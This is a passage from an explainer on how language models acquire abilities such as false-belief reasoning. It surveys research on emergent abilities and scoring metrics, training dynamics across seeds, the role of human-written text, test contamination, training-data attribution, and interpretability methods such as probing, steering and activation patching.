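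Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for exact answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They then counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, and by this measure the same answers showed steady improvement. When they added more questions, even the smallest models got more exact answers than chance would give.

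Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples of emergence. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under just two kinds of score, exact match and multiple choice. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. They also produced a jump on purpose, using a family of small networks that read handwritten digits. The networks improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain the ability abruptly when they earned a point only for getting a whole set of digits right.

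Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model got all 16 prompts right, which is a very strict score of this kind. If errors were scattered at random, a model that solved 5% of the tasks would have got about 83% of the prompts right, and one that solved 75% would have got about 98% right. The real errors were probably not random, because the older models did especially badly once he added characters with true beliefs. Still, much of the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 could be ordinary progress that the strict scoring exaggerated.

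Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tests, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were still at chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because they could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In their paper, he and his coauthors conclude more cautiously that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that real ones remain possible.

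Better scoring methods have not made abilities easy to forecast. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier finding that performance improves reliably with scale on as few as 39% of tests, and note that well-chosen scoring methods reduce the irregularity without removing it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed a simple curve under controlled conditions. Accuracy is harder to predict across models from different developers, partly because post-training brings out abilities that pretraining left hidden.

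### Models that differ only in their random numbers

Training starts from random parameters and usually presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even if everything else is the same. Developers seldom train a large model more than once, so they cannot easily tell whether it gained an ability because of its size or its seed.

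In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly.

The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size might see several failures followed by a success and conclude that the ability had appeared at that size. The smallest models never succeeded, so the ability did require a minimum size, but most models at that size still failed.

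If all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups, they should have merged under a score that gives credit for partial progress. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, and still found the two groups.

Training full language models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, to random values and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. When exam questions made up a tenth of the new training data, some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at or above chance. All the copies of a model three times as large scored around chance or better. The smaller model's results also split into groups when the researchers measured loss instead of exam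 scores. But most of each model's earlier training was intact, so the experiment is better evidence about how models relearn an exam format than about how an ability first arises.

Their grammar experiment is closer to the problem with Sally and her marble. They trained models from scratch to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" Every question in the training data fitted two rules, one based on the structure of the sentence, as in English, and the other based only on the order of the words. They then tested the models on sentences where the rules gave different answers.

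Most of the six-layer models got nearly all of these right, and some got nearly all of them wrong. Each model had learned one of the rules, and the seed determined which. So two developers could use the same data and architecture and still get models that follow different rules, just as two networks could both predict "basket" for different reasons.

### Jumps in the probability of the right token

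Zhao and colleagues mostly compared finished models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps during training. They used 50 training runs from Pythia, a family of open-weight models with published checkpoints. The runs covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

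In one task, the model reads a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and has to predict the missing digit. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to the right digit instead of using an all-or-nothing score. This probability stayed very low for much of the run and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing varied a lot between seeds. Models of the two largest sizes learned the task in every run, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

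The researchers then compared the checkpoints from just before and just after the jump. Before the jump, some attention heads spread their weight almost evenly over earlier tokens. Afterwards, one of these heads gave most of its weight to the token just before the current one, and another gave most of its weight to the token the model needed to copy. Together, these two heads let the model find where the same sequence had occurred before and repeat what came next.

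To test whether the new attention patterns caused the jump, they used a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. They ran the later checkpoint on the text and recorded how much attention weight each head gave to each token. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text, replacing the attention weights of selected heads with the recorded ones and leaving its parameters unchanged. Replacing the attention weights of up to 16 heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. So the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

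They found similar jumps in three other tasks. The model had to complete a word that had occurred earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or work out who receives something, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In the last task, one head gave a lot of weight to "John" before the jump and most of its weight to "Mary" after it.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that scoring creates all the jumps, because Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the probability of getting each token right changes smoothly. Still, a token's probability can rise steeply while the model's underlying score for it increases steadily. Later Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, apart, so the change between them could have been fairly gradual.

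The researchers' experiments with artificial tasks partly answer these objections. In one, a small network had to work out each of 16 output digits from three specific digits of a 16-digit input. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the network learned an output. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the difficulty lay in finding which inputs to use.

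Baherwani and colleagues also found that performance on different examples of the same task jumped at different times. Averaging over many examples would smooth out these jumps, so a smooth average does not show that the model learned each example gradually. For the copying task, the sets of important heads in the 410-million-parameter models overlapped between examples nearly five times as much as expected by chance, so the models seem to use some of the same mechanisms for different examples.

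An ability can also develop gradually inside a network before it shows in the answers. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that useful internal features built up slowly in models that then mastered a whole task suddenly. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), researchers trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, and recorded when an attention head that attends to the previous token formed in each. They used this to predict when the model would suddenly learn to continue repeated sequences, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. This method works only if researchers already know which component to watch.

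Changes of this kind are not always permanent. Baherwani and colleagues found that once a model had learned one of their tasks, it did not lose it. But *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models whose performance on certain tests went up and down during pretraining, even when the researchers scored them on the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. The models' scores on ten common sets of questions were stable. For some abilities, the result may depend on which checkpoint a researcher tests.

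### How many small jumps can produce a smooth loss curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how the average loss could fall smoothly even if a model learns abruptly. They suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. Each skill helps with only a small share of tokens, so learning one barely changes the average loss, as in the Sally example. If a model learns many thousands of skills at different times, the individual drops would be too small to pick out on a graph of the average.

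The theory also explains the shape of the curve. Suppose the model learns the most frequently used skills first, the share of tokens needing the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant, and every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. After the model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is roughly proportional to n^−α. This is a power law, like the curve researchers find when they plot loss against model size.

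Michaud and colleagues trained a network on 500 artificial tasks, some much more common than others. In each task, the network received a string of zeros and ones and predicted whether three particular digits added up to an odd or an even number. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly.

The results were less clear on real text, where the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular Pythia model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once. They acknowledge that gradual learning may be a simpler assumption, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run at each size. The later studies with many seeds make noise a less likely explanation for the tasks they covered,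 but they do not show that models learn everything in separate pieces.

Other researchers have criticised the details. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the theory usually treats skills as independent, although some build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how the loss falls as the number of parameters grows, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with further training. The more basic idea that an average can hide jumps has held up better. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss of language models separately for different groups of examples and found jumps that the average had hidden.

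The theory assumes that larger models learn more skills simply because they have more room. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a more specific reason. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of made-up tasks. One task was to compare two tokens by a hidden order. The rarest version appeared once in every ten batches.

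Larger models learned rarer tasks. They also did better on pairs of tokens they had never seen, so they had learned something about the hidden order rather than just memorising the examples. In another test, the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but bunched them together, with longer gaps in between. The models learned the task less well as the gaps grew longer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that small models keep overwriting what they learn from rare examples. A small model never gets good enough at common tasks, so training on them keeps making large changes to its parameters, which undo what it learned from one rare example before the next arrives. A larger model soon handles the common tasks well, so training on them changes its parameters less, and what it learns from rare examples can accumulate. The researchers present this as one cause among several and did not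 test the largest models. If they are right, adding examples of a task might sometimes be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model.

### From copying to false beliefs

Passages that depend on a mistaken belief are probably rarer than passages that repeat a word, so these findings might help explain why small early models failed false-belief tasks. But none of the experiments tested this; they used arithmetic, grammar, exam formats, copying and similar tasks. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. The task closest to a social one is working out who receives the drink, but it does not require inferring what anyone believes.

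The choice of scoring method also doesn't explain how a model does something. If a better scoring method turned GPT-4's jump on Kosinski's test into a smooth curve, builders still would not know what had been improving. Finding the cause of a jump can explain more, depending on the task. Copying is so simple that identifying an attention head that finds the right token to copy explains most of how the model does it.

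Suppose researchers tried the same patching on the Sally story and found that "basket" becomes likely once a particular head gives most of its weight to the earlier word "basket". They would know when the answer changed and which component changed it. But the same head could be part of a network that tracks what Sally saw, or of one that repeats the first place mentioned. To tell these apart, they would have to find out what causes the head to give that word most of its weight.

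## The view that human text explains the ability

Some researchers look for the explanation in the training text rather than the network. People wrote most of that text, so a program that tracks their beliefs and aims should predict their next word better. On this view, nobody had to design social inference, because the training goal rewarded it.

### From the author's beliefs to Sally's

The clearest statement of the argument is *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), by Jacob Andreas of MIT. Andreas starts from a standard account of action in philosophy. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces some text U. The probability of the text is then:

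p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I), summed over all possible B, D and I

Training data contain only texts, but the first half of a text is evidence about the writer's beliefs and aims, which help predict the second half. Suppose an author has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To predict the rest, it helps to estimate what else a person with this odd belief would believe. Facts about rutabagas are not much help. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) applies the same account to reports of a coin toss, which depend on what the writer saw and wants to say as well as on the coin.

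Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believed the statements in set A, another believed those in set B, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements its author believed, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network of an older design to predict the next token in these articles.

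The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but most of the articles the network generated did not. About a third were consistent with an A author and a third with a B author. A simple classifier could identify which kind of author had written a new article 98% of the time, using the network's activations partway through it. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it generated A statements 89% of the time. So the network had learned an unlabelled fact about authors, and its predictions depended on it.

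Andreas describes a similar result with real text. In a 2017 experiment, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted high or low ratings with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at an extreme value, the network wrote glowing or scathing reviews.

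There is also some evidence about aims. Lin and colleagues (2022) asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt presented the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith, and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts gave information about the questions, so the difference came from the kind of author each suggested.

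All these systems are old, most are tiny, and the traits are simple. A reviewer who likes a product uses words like "great", so a network can follow the tone of a review without representing anything about a mind.

Sally's story needs a further step, because its author knows that the marble is in the box. A network that tracked only the author's beliefs would therefore predict "box". The author writes "basket" because Sally believes the marble is there, so a good predictor has to track her beliefs separately from the author's. Andreas thinks that models sometimes do this. In one of his examples, Pat is about to see a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum. When the prompt called Pat a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this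 was wrong. This is only an anecdote, and Andreas claims only approximate and partial success.

### 41 models and 613 people

Psychologists had their own reason to test how much can be learned from text alone. Some of them think children learn about beliefs partly from language, for example from verbs such as "know" and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". A language model has no social life and no body, so any ability it shows on a false-belief task is one that a learner could in principle get from text.

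In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote the 192 passages that Kouwenhoven and colleagues later used, and gave them to GPT-3 and to people. In one passage, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, either while he is away or while he watches. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues repeated the test on 41 open-weight models from five families, using the human answers from the first study.

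For each passage, they took the model's probabilities for the starting location and the final one, and calculated:

log odds = log p(start) − log p(end)

In the invented figures for Sally, the network late in training gives "basket" a probability of 0.80 and "box" 0.15, so its log odds of "basket" over "box" are about 1.67. Midway through training, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.70, and the log odds are about −1.25. The log odds should be positive if the character missed the move and negative if the character saw it.

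A model can respond to what Sean saw and still have poor accuracy. For example, if it always favours the box, but less strongly when Sean watched the move, it gets only half the passages right. To detect this kind of response, the researchers fitted an equation that predicted a model's log odds from four things: whether the character saw the move, how the last sentence was worded, which location the passage mentioned first, and which it mentioned last. They then checked whether dropping the first of these made the fit significantly worse, using a stricter threshold because they ran the test 41 times.

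Fourteen of the 41 models passed, all of them in the right direction. The 41 models averaged 56.4% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The best models, all 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 in the first study. People scored 82.7%.

One of those best versions had no post-training, which is good evidence that text is enough to produce some of the ability. The evidence from GPT-3 had been weaker. When the model had to produce the word itself, the largest version without instruction training got 60.4% right, while the version with it got 73.4%.

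The researchers also tested whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. They predicted each person's answer from a model's log odds for the same passage, along with the wording and the order of the locations. Then they added whether the character had seen the move. This improved the prediction a great deal for all 41 models, which it should not have done if the log odds already captured how that fact affects people. Alone, the best model's log odds explained 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage.

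Larger models did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But this trend is a poor guide to how still larger models perform. The researchers also tested seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more. All seven responded to what the character saw, but none beat the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 or fully accounted for the human answers.

The human score also calls for some caution. In the first study, Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online, gave each of them one passage, and checked their reading by asking where the object had been at the start and at the end. They dropped the 513 who got either question wrong, along with a few others, which left 613. If they had kept everyone who named one of the two locations, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Dropping people seems fair, because most of the wrong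 answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests those people probably hadn't read the passage properly. Still, the eight-point gap between people and models depends partly on which participants are included.

People do better than the models after far less exposure to language, which is the important result for psychologists. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears 30 to 110 million words by the age of ten, whereas GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion. The 27 models that failed matter as much as the 14 that passed when trying to explain the models. Their builders also trained them on human text with the same goal, so the argument that the ability comes from text written by people applies equally to them.

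The amount of text and the size of the model both seem to matter. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested OLMo 2 and the Pythia models on the same passages. The Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text, performed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not benefit from the extra text.

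### What the word "thinks" does

Half the passages end with a phrase like "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the other half with one like "Sean goes to get the book from the". The right answer is the same for both, but GPT-3 leaned towards the old location after "thinks" and towards the real one after "goes to get". The 2026 study found the same tendency on average across the 41 models, with a stronger effect in the larger ones.

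People also showed the effect of "thinks", and its size in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models. But what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model. So the statistics of text could explain how people respond to "thinks", but on this evidence they can't explain how strongly people respond to what a character saw.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the effect in OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

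| Parameters | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94% in the second column of results, but after "thinks" it also chose the old location in 81% of the passages where the character had watched the object move. A researcher who tested only false beliefs, and only with "thinks", would have badly overrated the model.

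Linguists have an explanation for this. "Know" is a factive verb, so a speaker who uses it takes what follows to be true. "Think" is non-factive, so what follows may be true or false. A speaker who is sure that the shop is shut will normally say that Alex knows it is shut. If the speaker says that Alex thinks it is shut, the listener may suspect that it is open. Linguists call this weak suggestion an anti-presupposition. If writers tend to choose "thinks" when a belief is false, a model trained on their text can learn to expect a mistake after the word. A steering experiment by Kouwenhoven and colleagues supports this account.

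Trott and colleagues suggest that the link between "thinks" and mistaken beliefs is easier to learn from text than who saw what. The link depends on one common word, while working out where Sean will look may require keeping track of the whole scene, including what each person knows.

This effect is some of the best evidence that models absorb social habits from human text, because nobody designed it and people show it to a similar degree. But it also shows how models can learn a shortcut from text. Rivière and colleagues changed the last sentence to ask about the person who had moved the object, who therefore knew where it was. Both the word "thinks" and the fact that the other character had missed the move still shifted the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 towards the old location. A network that kept a separate record of each person's beliefs should not mix them up like this.

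### Many solutions to one goal

The main objection to the argument from authorship is that it explains why tracking beliefs would be useful without showing that a network does it. Only p(U) affects the loss. The beliefs, desires and intentions on the right of the equation are the theorist's way of breaking p(U) down. Tracking beliefs and relying on memorised story patterns could produce the same loss, just as the two networks gave "basket" the same probability. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) proposes a third possibility, a general-purpose computation that is not specifically about minds.

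Andreas concedes much of this. Researchers spent decades trying to get programs to discover the grammar of a language from unlabelled sentences, but the programs often produced the wrong hidden structure, sometimes because more than one fitted the data. A few dozen labelled examples greatly improved the results. He suggests that labelling a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help language models in the same way.

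A defender of the argument could reply that memorised stories would not help with the 192 passages, which were new. Because of the test's design, some simple rules would also fail. A model that always chose the old location after "thinks" and the real one after "goes to get" would score exactly 50%, so the best models must have learned something more.

The model could still have learned something fairly shallow. In the example passages, the character who knows about the move "watches" it, and the character who doesn't is "away" or "doesn't see". A model could get every such passage right by linking the first kind of wording with the new location and the second with the old one. Whether that counts as tracking beliefs depends on how widely the link applies.

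Researchers who study animals have long faced the same problem. A chimpanzee that seems to know what a rival can see may only be responding to the direction of the rival's head. Trott and colleagues favour the philosopher Marta Halina's answer, which is to vary the cues. If an animal treats closed eyes, a solid barrier and a turned head alike, it has probably grouped them as cases of not seeing. Testing models this way would eliminate many shallow rules as explanations of their behaviour. But the results would be less decisive than for a chimpanzee, because a model's training text may contain each of those cues thousands of times.

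The objection is hard to dismiss because the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same data learned different rules of grammar. Similarly, a description of the training text and goal is probably not enough to explain how a network answers questions about Sally.

### Test stories in the training text

A model may also do well because its training text included the test. The Sally-and-Anne story appears in textbooks, lecture notes and many web pages. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) treats the failures on slightly altered versions as a sign that models have learned this particular problem too well. It introduces a program that generates long stories with random events, which are unlikely to exist anywhere else. Keller and Eisenmann report that an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote all 40 of Kosinski's tasks from scratch.

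New stories don't remove the problem entirely, because they usually keep the old plot, and a model trained on hundreds of such stories can recognise the plot even when the names are different.

Researchers can search for leaked test items when a developer publishes the training data. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did this for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. They searched the index of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for the addresses where the 192 passages are stored. They found seven captures of those pages, but none contained the passages. They also compared the passages with the examples used in post-training, about 437,000 for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3, and found no matches.

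This is strong evidence that the models had not simply memorised the answers, but the researchers searched for exact wording, so they would have missed a paraphrase. They also ruled out some kinds of source, including academic papers, as unlikely to contain the passages, although the 2022 paper by Trott and colleagues prints examples of them. Those few examples could hardly explain scores across 12 different stories.

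Nobody outside the company can do such a search for a closed model. Trott and colleagues point out that most providers do not disclose a closed model's size, how much text it was trained on, or whether and how it was trained to follow instructions. Providers also withdraw old models, including the GPT-3 version in the first study, so other researchers can no longer repeat that experiment.

Hu and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call "training away". A company can keep updating a closed model after its release, and may train it on the very questions that researchers have sent it. The model then gets those questions right without getting better at others. Writing new stories does not solve this, because the company has each story once someone tests the model on it. Hu and colleagues recommend using open models that nobody updates, which excludes the most capable ones.

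### Tracing an answer back to the training text

Even when the training data are public, finding a story in them does not show that it affected the model's answer. Researchers try to measure such effects with training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. The most direct method would be to remove one document, retrain the model and compare the two versions, but repeating this for billions of documents would take too much computation.

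Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. As *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains, they measure what would happen if one training example counted very slightly more. Let θ be the model's parameters, ℓ(z, θ) the loss on a training example z, and f(θ) the log probability of the answer "basket". Then:

influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The last term, ∇ℓ, lists how the loss on the example changes with each parameter. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying ∇ℓ by the inverse of H, with a minus sign, gives the direction in which the parameters would move if the example counted a little more. The first term, ∇f, lists how the log probability of "basket" changes with each parameter. A large positive value for the whole expression means the example pushed the model towards "basket".

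The difficulty is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it would have more than 10²⁰ entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC. The version in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* covers only the feedforward networks, so it could miss a training example that mainly changed which tokens an attention head attends to. That is a serious limitation if attention patterns matter as much as they did in the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues.

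The approximations still take a lot of computation. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that EK-FAC needs a lot of time and storage before it can score a single example. The paper's proposed method was about a hundred times faster on the largest Pythia models tested, but that comparison scored only 400 pieces of training text. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests three methods on models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Even at that scale, its grammar experiments score only a sample of five million sentences because scoring everything would take too much computation.

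Checking estimates of which sentences taught a model something takes far more computing time than making them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes estimates of which sentences teach a model particular points of grammar. Making them took 190 hours of processor time. To check them, the researchers removed up to 60,000 sentences at a time, retrained the models and compared them with models trained with random sentences removed instead. They trained 275 models in all, which took about 5,700 hours on faster processors.

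As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on social inference. If the documents that most influenced the answer "basket" were mostly descriptions of the Sally-and-Anne test, that would suggest the network had memorised the plot, whereas novels, court reports and gossip about people with mistaken beliefs would suggest it had learned something broader. Neither result would show what the network had learned from those documents, but builders would at least know which ones to examine.

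### Taking the stories out

A more direct test is to remove the suspected cause from the training text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose leaving out stories in the standard false-belief format. If the model still passed false-belief tests, it could not have relied on a memorised version of that format. Hu and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion to train models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe". Children's exposure to these words is linked to their understanding of other minds, and the experiment could show whether the same is true of models.

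Nobody seems to have carried out either experiment for social inference, and one likely reason is the amount of computing required. The grammar models took a median of 23 hours each to train on a single processor, so the researchers could train hundreds. Small models fail the false-belief passages whatever text they are trained on, and according to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 needed at least 300 billion tokens of training before it stayed above chance on them. A proper experiment would require several such models, including some trained with random text removed, since a model might get worse just from having less training text.

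Deciding what to remove is also difficult. A filter that deletes every sentence containing "know" or "believe" removes much of ordinary conversation, but it keeps a description of a man searching the wrong drawer for his keys, which implies a false belief without using either word. If the model then failed at social inference, the cause could be the loss of those words or the loss of so much conversation.

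One existing model comes close to a removal experiment by accident. talkie-lm trained *talkie 13b*, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, half a century before Wimmer and Perner devised the false-belief task. It also trained a twin on modern text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. One aim was to avoid leaked test items. *Introducing talkie* shows a model of this kind solving a simple Python problem after seeing a few examples in the prompt, although its training text was published before programming languages existed.

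No one seems to have published false-belief results for the pair yet. The comparison would have to use the versions without post-training, because the makers used another language model to judge the older model's answers in post-training, which could have introduced modern habits. Both models might also fail because 260 billion tokens is too little training text. But if both passed, leaked copies of the psychologists' tests could not explain the older model's success. It would have had to learn from text written before the Sally-Anne test existed, which includes many novels about misunderstandings.

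## The view that the explanation lies in the network's internal steps

If the model trained on text from before 1931 passed a false-belief test, its makers would know what kind of text is enough to teach the ability. They still would not know how the network gets from the story about Sally to the word "basket". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out. They consider an ability explained when someone can identify the internal steps that produce an answer and predictably change the answer by changing those steps.

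Millière and Buckner (2024) make the philosophical case for this view in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. One can understand a mechanical clock by opening it and seeing how the parts move the hands, but a neural network is too complex for that. Millière and Buckner therefore adopt a standard account of causes. On this account, X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. Researchers therefore have to intervene in the network, because watching it run shows only which things occur together.

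In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) want a simple algorithm that people can follow, and evidence that it faithfully simplifies what the network does and is not a "just-so" story. Studying networks is in one respect easier than studying brains, economies or the weather, because researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly.

### Reading a belief off the activations

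The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact about a text from the activations a model computes while reading it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to look for beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows the story.

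For each attention head, the researchers took the list of activations x at the last token and calculated:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights and b is a single number, both learned from labelled examples. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

Many heads carried enough information to tell whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

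A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the word would have no function in the pond.

Zhu and colleagues therefore tried steering, adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. They used the direction that their probes associated with false statements that the character believes. Steering along it raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66% and lowered its accuracy on true-belief stories from 95% to 85%. Random directions made almost no difference.

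Despite that trade-off, the share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so the model had become better at telling the versions apart, not just readier to treat characters as mistaken. The result for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model was weaker. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so steering mostly changed which answer the model favoured.

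These experiments are good evidence that something in the middle layers affects answers about beliefs. They do not show how the model works out what Noor believes, or what later layers do with the result.

### Copying activations from one story to another

Baherwani and colleagues used activation patching to find which attention heads caused a jump during training. The method can also show where in a network the relevant information is at each layer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) began by using it this way in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, with short stories they had written for the study.

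In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the prompt's rules, characters have beliefs only about what they do or see, and the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container. The model should therefore answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

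The researchers replaced Bob with David in the story but still asked about Bob, and the model answered "unknown". They then copied in the activations for Bob's name from a run on the original story, and the answer changed to "beer". They repeated this at each layer, and for the containers and drinks as well as the names, to follow the information through the network. Information about the character and the container reached the last token of the prompt first, and information about the drink replaced it in later layers.

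This shows where the information goes but not what it is. The activations for "Bob" might contain his name, or they might only record that he is the first person in the story. To find out, researchers need a hypothesis about what each set of activations represents and a test that could show it is wrong.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Suppose a network can add three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. Given 2, 3 and 4, the proposed algorithm would compute 5 and then 9. Given 5, 1 and 7, it would compute 6 and then 13. Replacing the 5 computed in the first problem with the 6 from the second would change the first answer from 9 to 10.

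The researcher can now do the same to the network. They pick the activations they think hold the sum of the first two numbers, copy them from the run on the second problem into the run on the first, and check whether the network also outputs 10. This is a demanding test because 10 is not the right answer to either problem. If the activations held the final answer, the network would output 13, and if they held nothing relevant, it would still output 9.

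Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines the resulting score, called interchange intervention accuracy. For N swaps:

accuracy = (number of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer) / N

A score of 1 means that the algorithm predicted the effect of every swap in the test. The lower the score, the more roughly the algorithm describes the network. The score can be low even if the network and the algorithm answer every ordinary question correctly, because they may reach the answers by different steps. It therefore addresses Hu and colleagues' distinction between matching people's answers and matching how people reach them, although it compares the network with a proposed algorithm rather than with people.

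### How Llama answers a question about Bob

Prakash and colleagues proposed an algorithm for the restaurant stories and tested it mainly in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters. This was one of only three models, of the 15 they considered, that got more than 80% right both with and without a statement about who could see whom. The other two were Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with instruction training got only 36% and 52%, although versions of that model had done best on the passages by Trott and colleagues.

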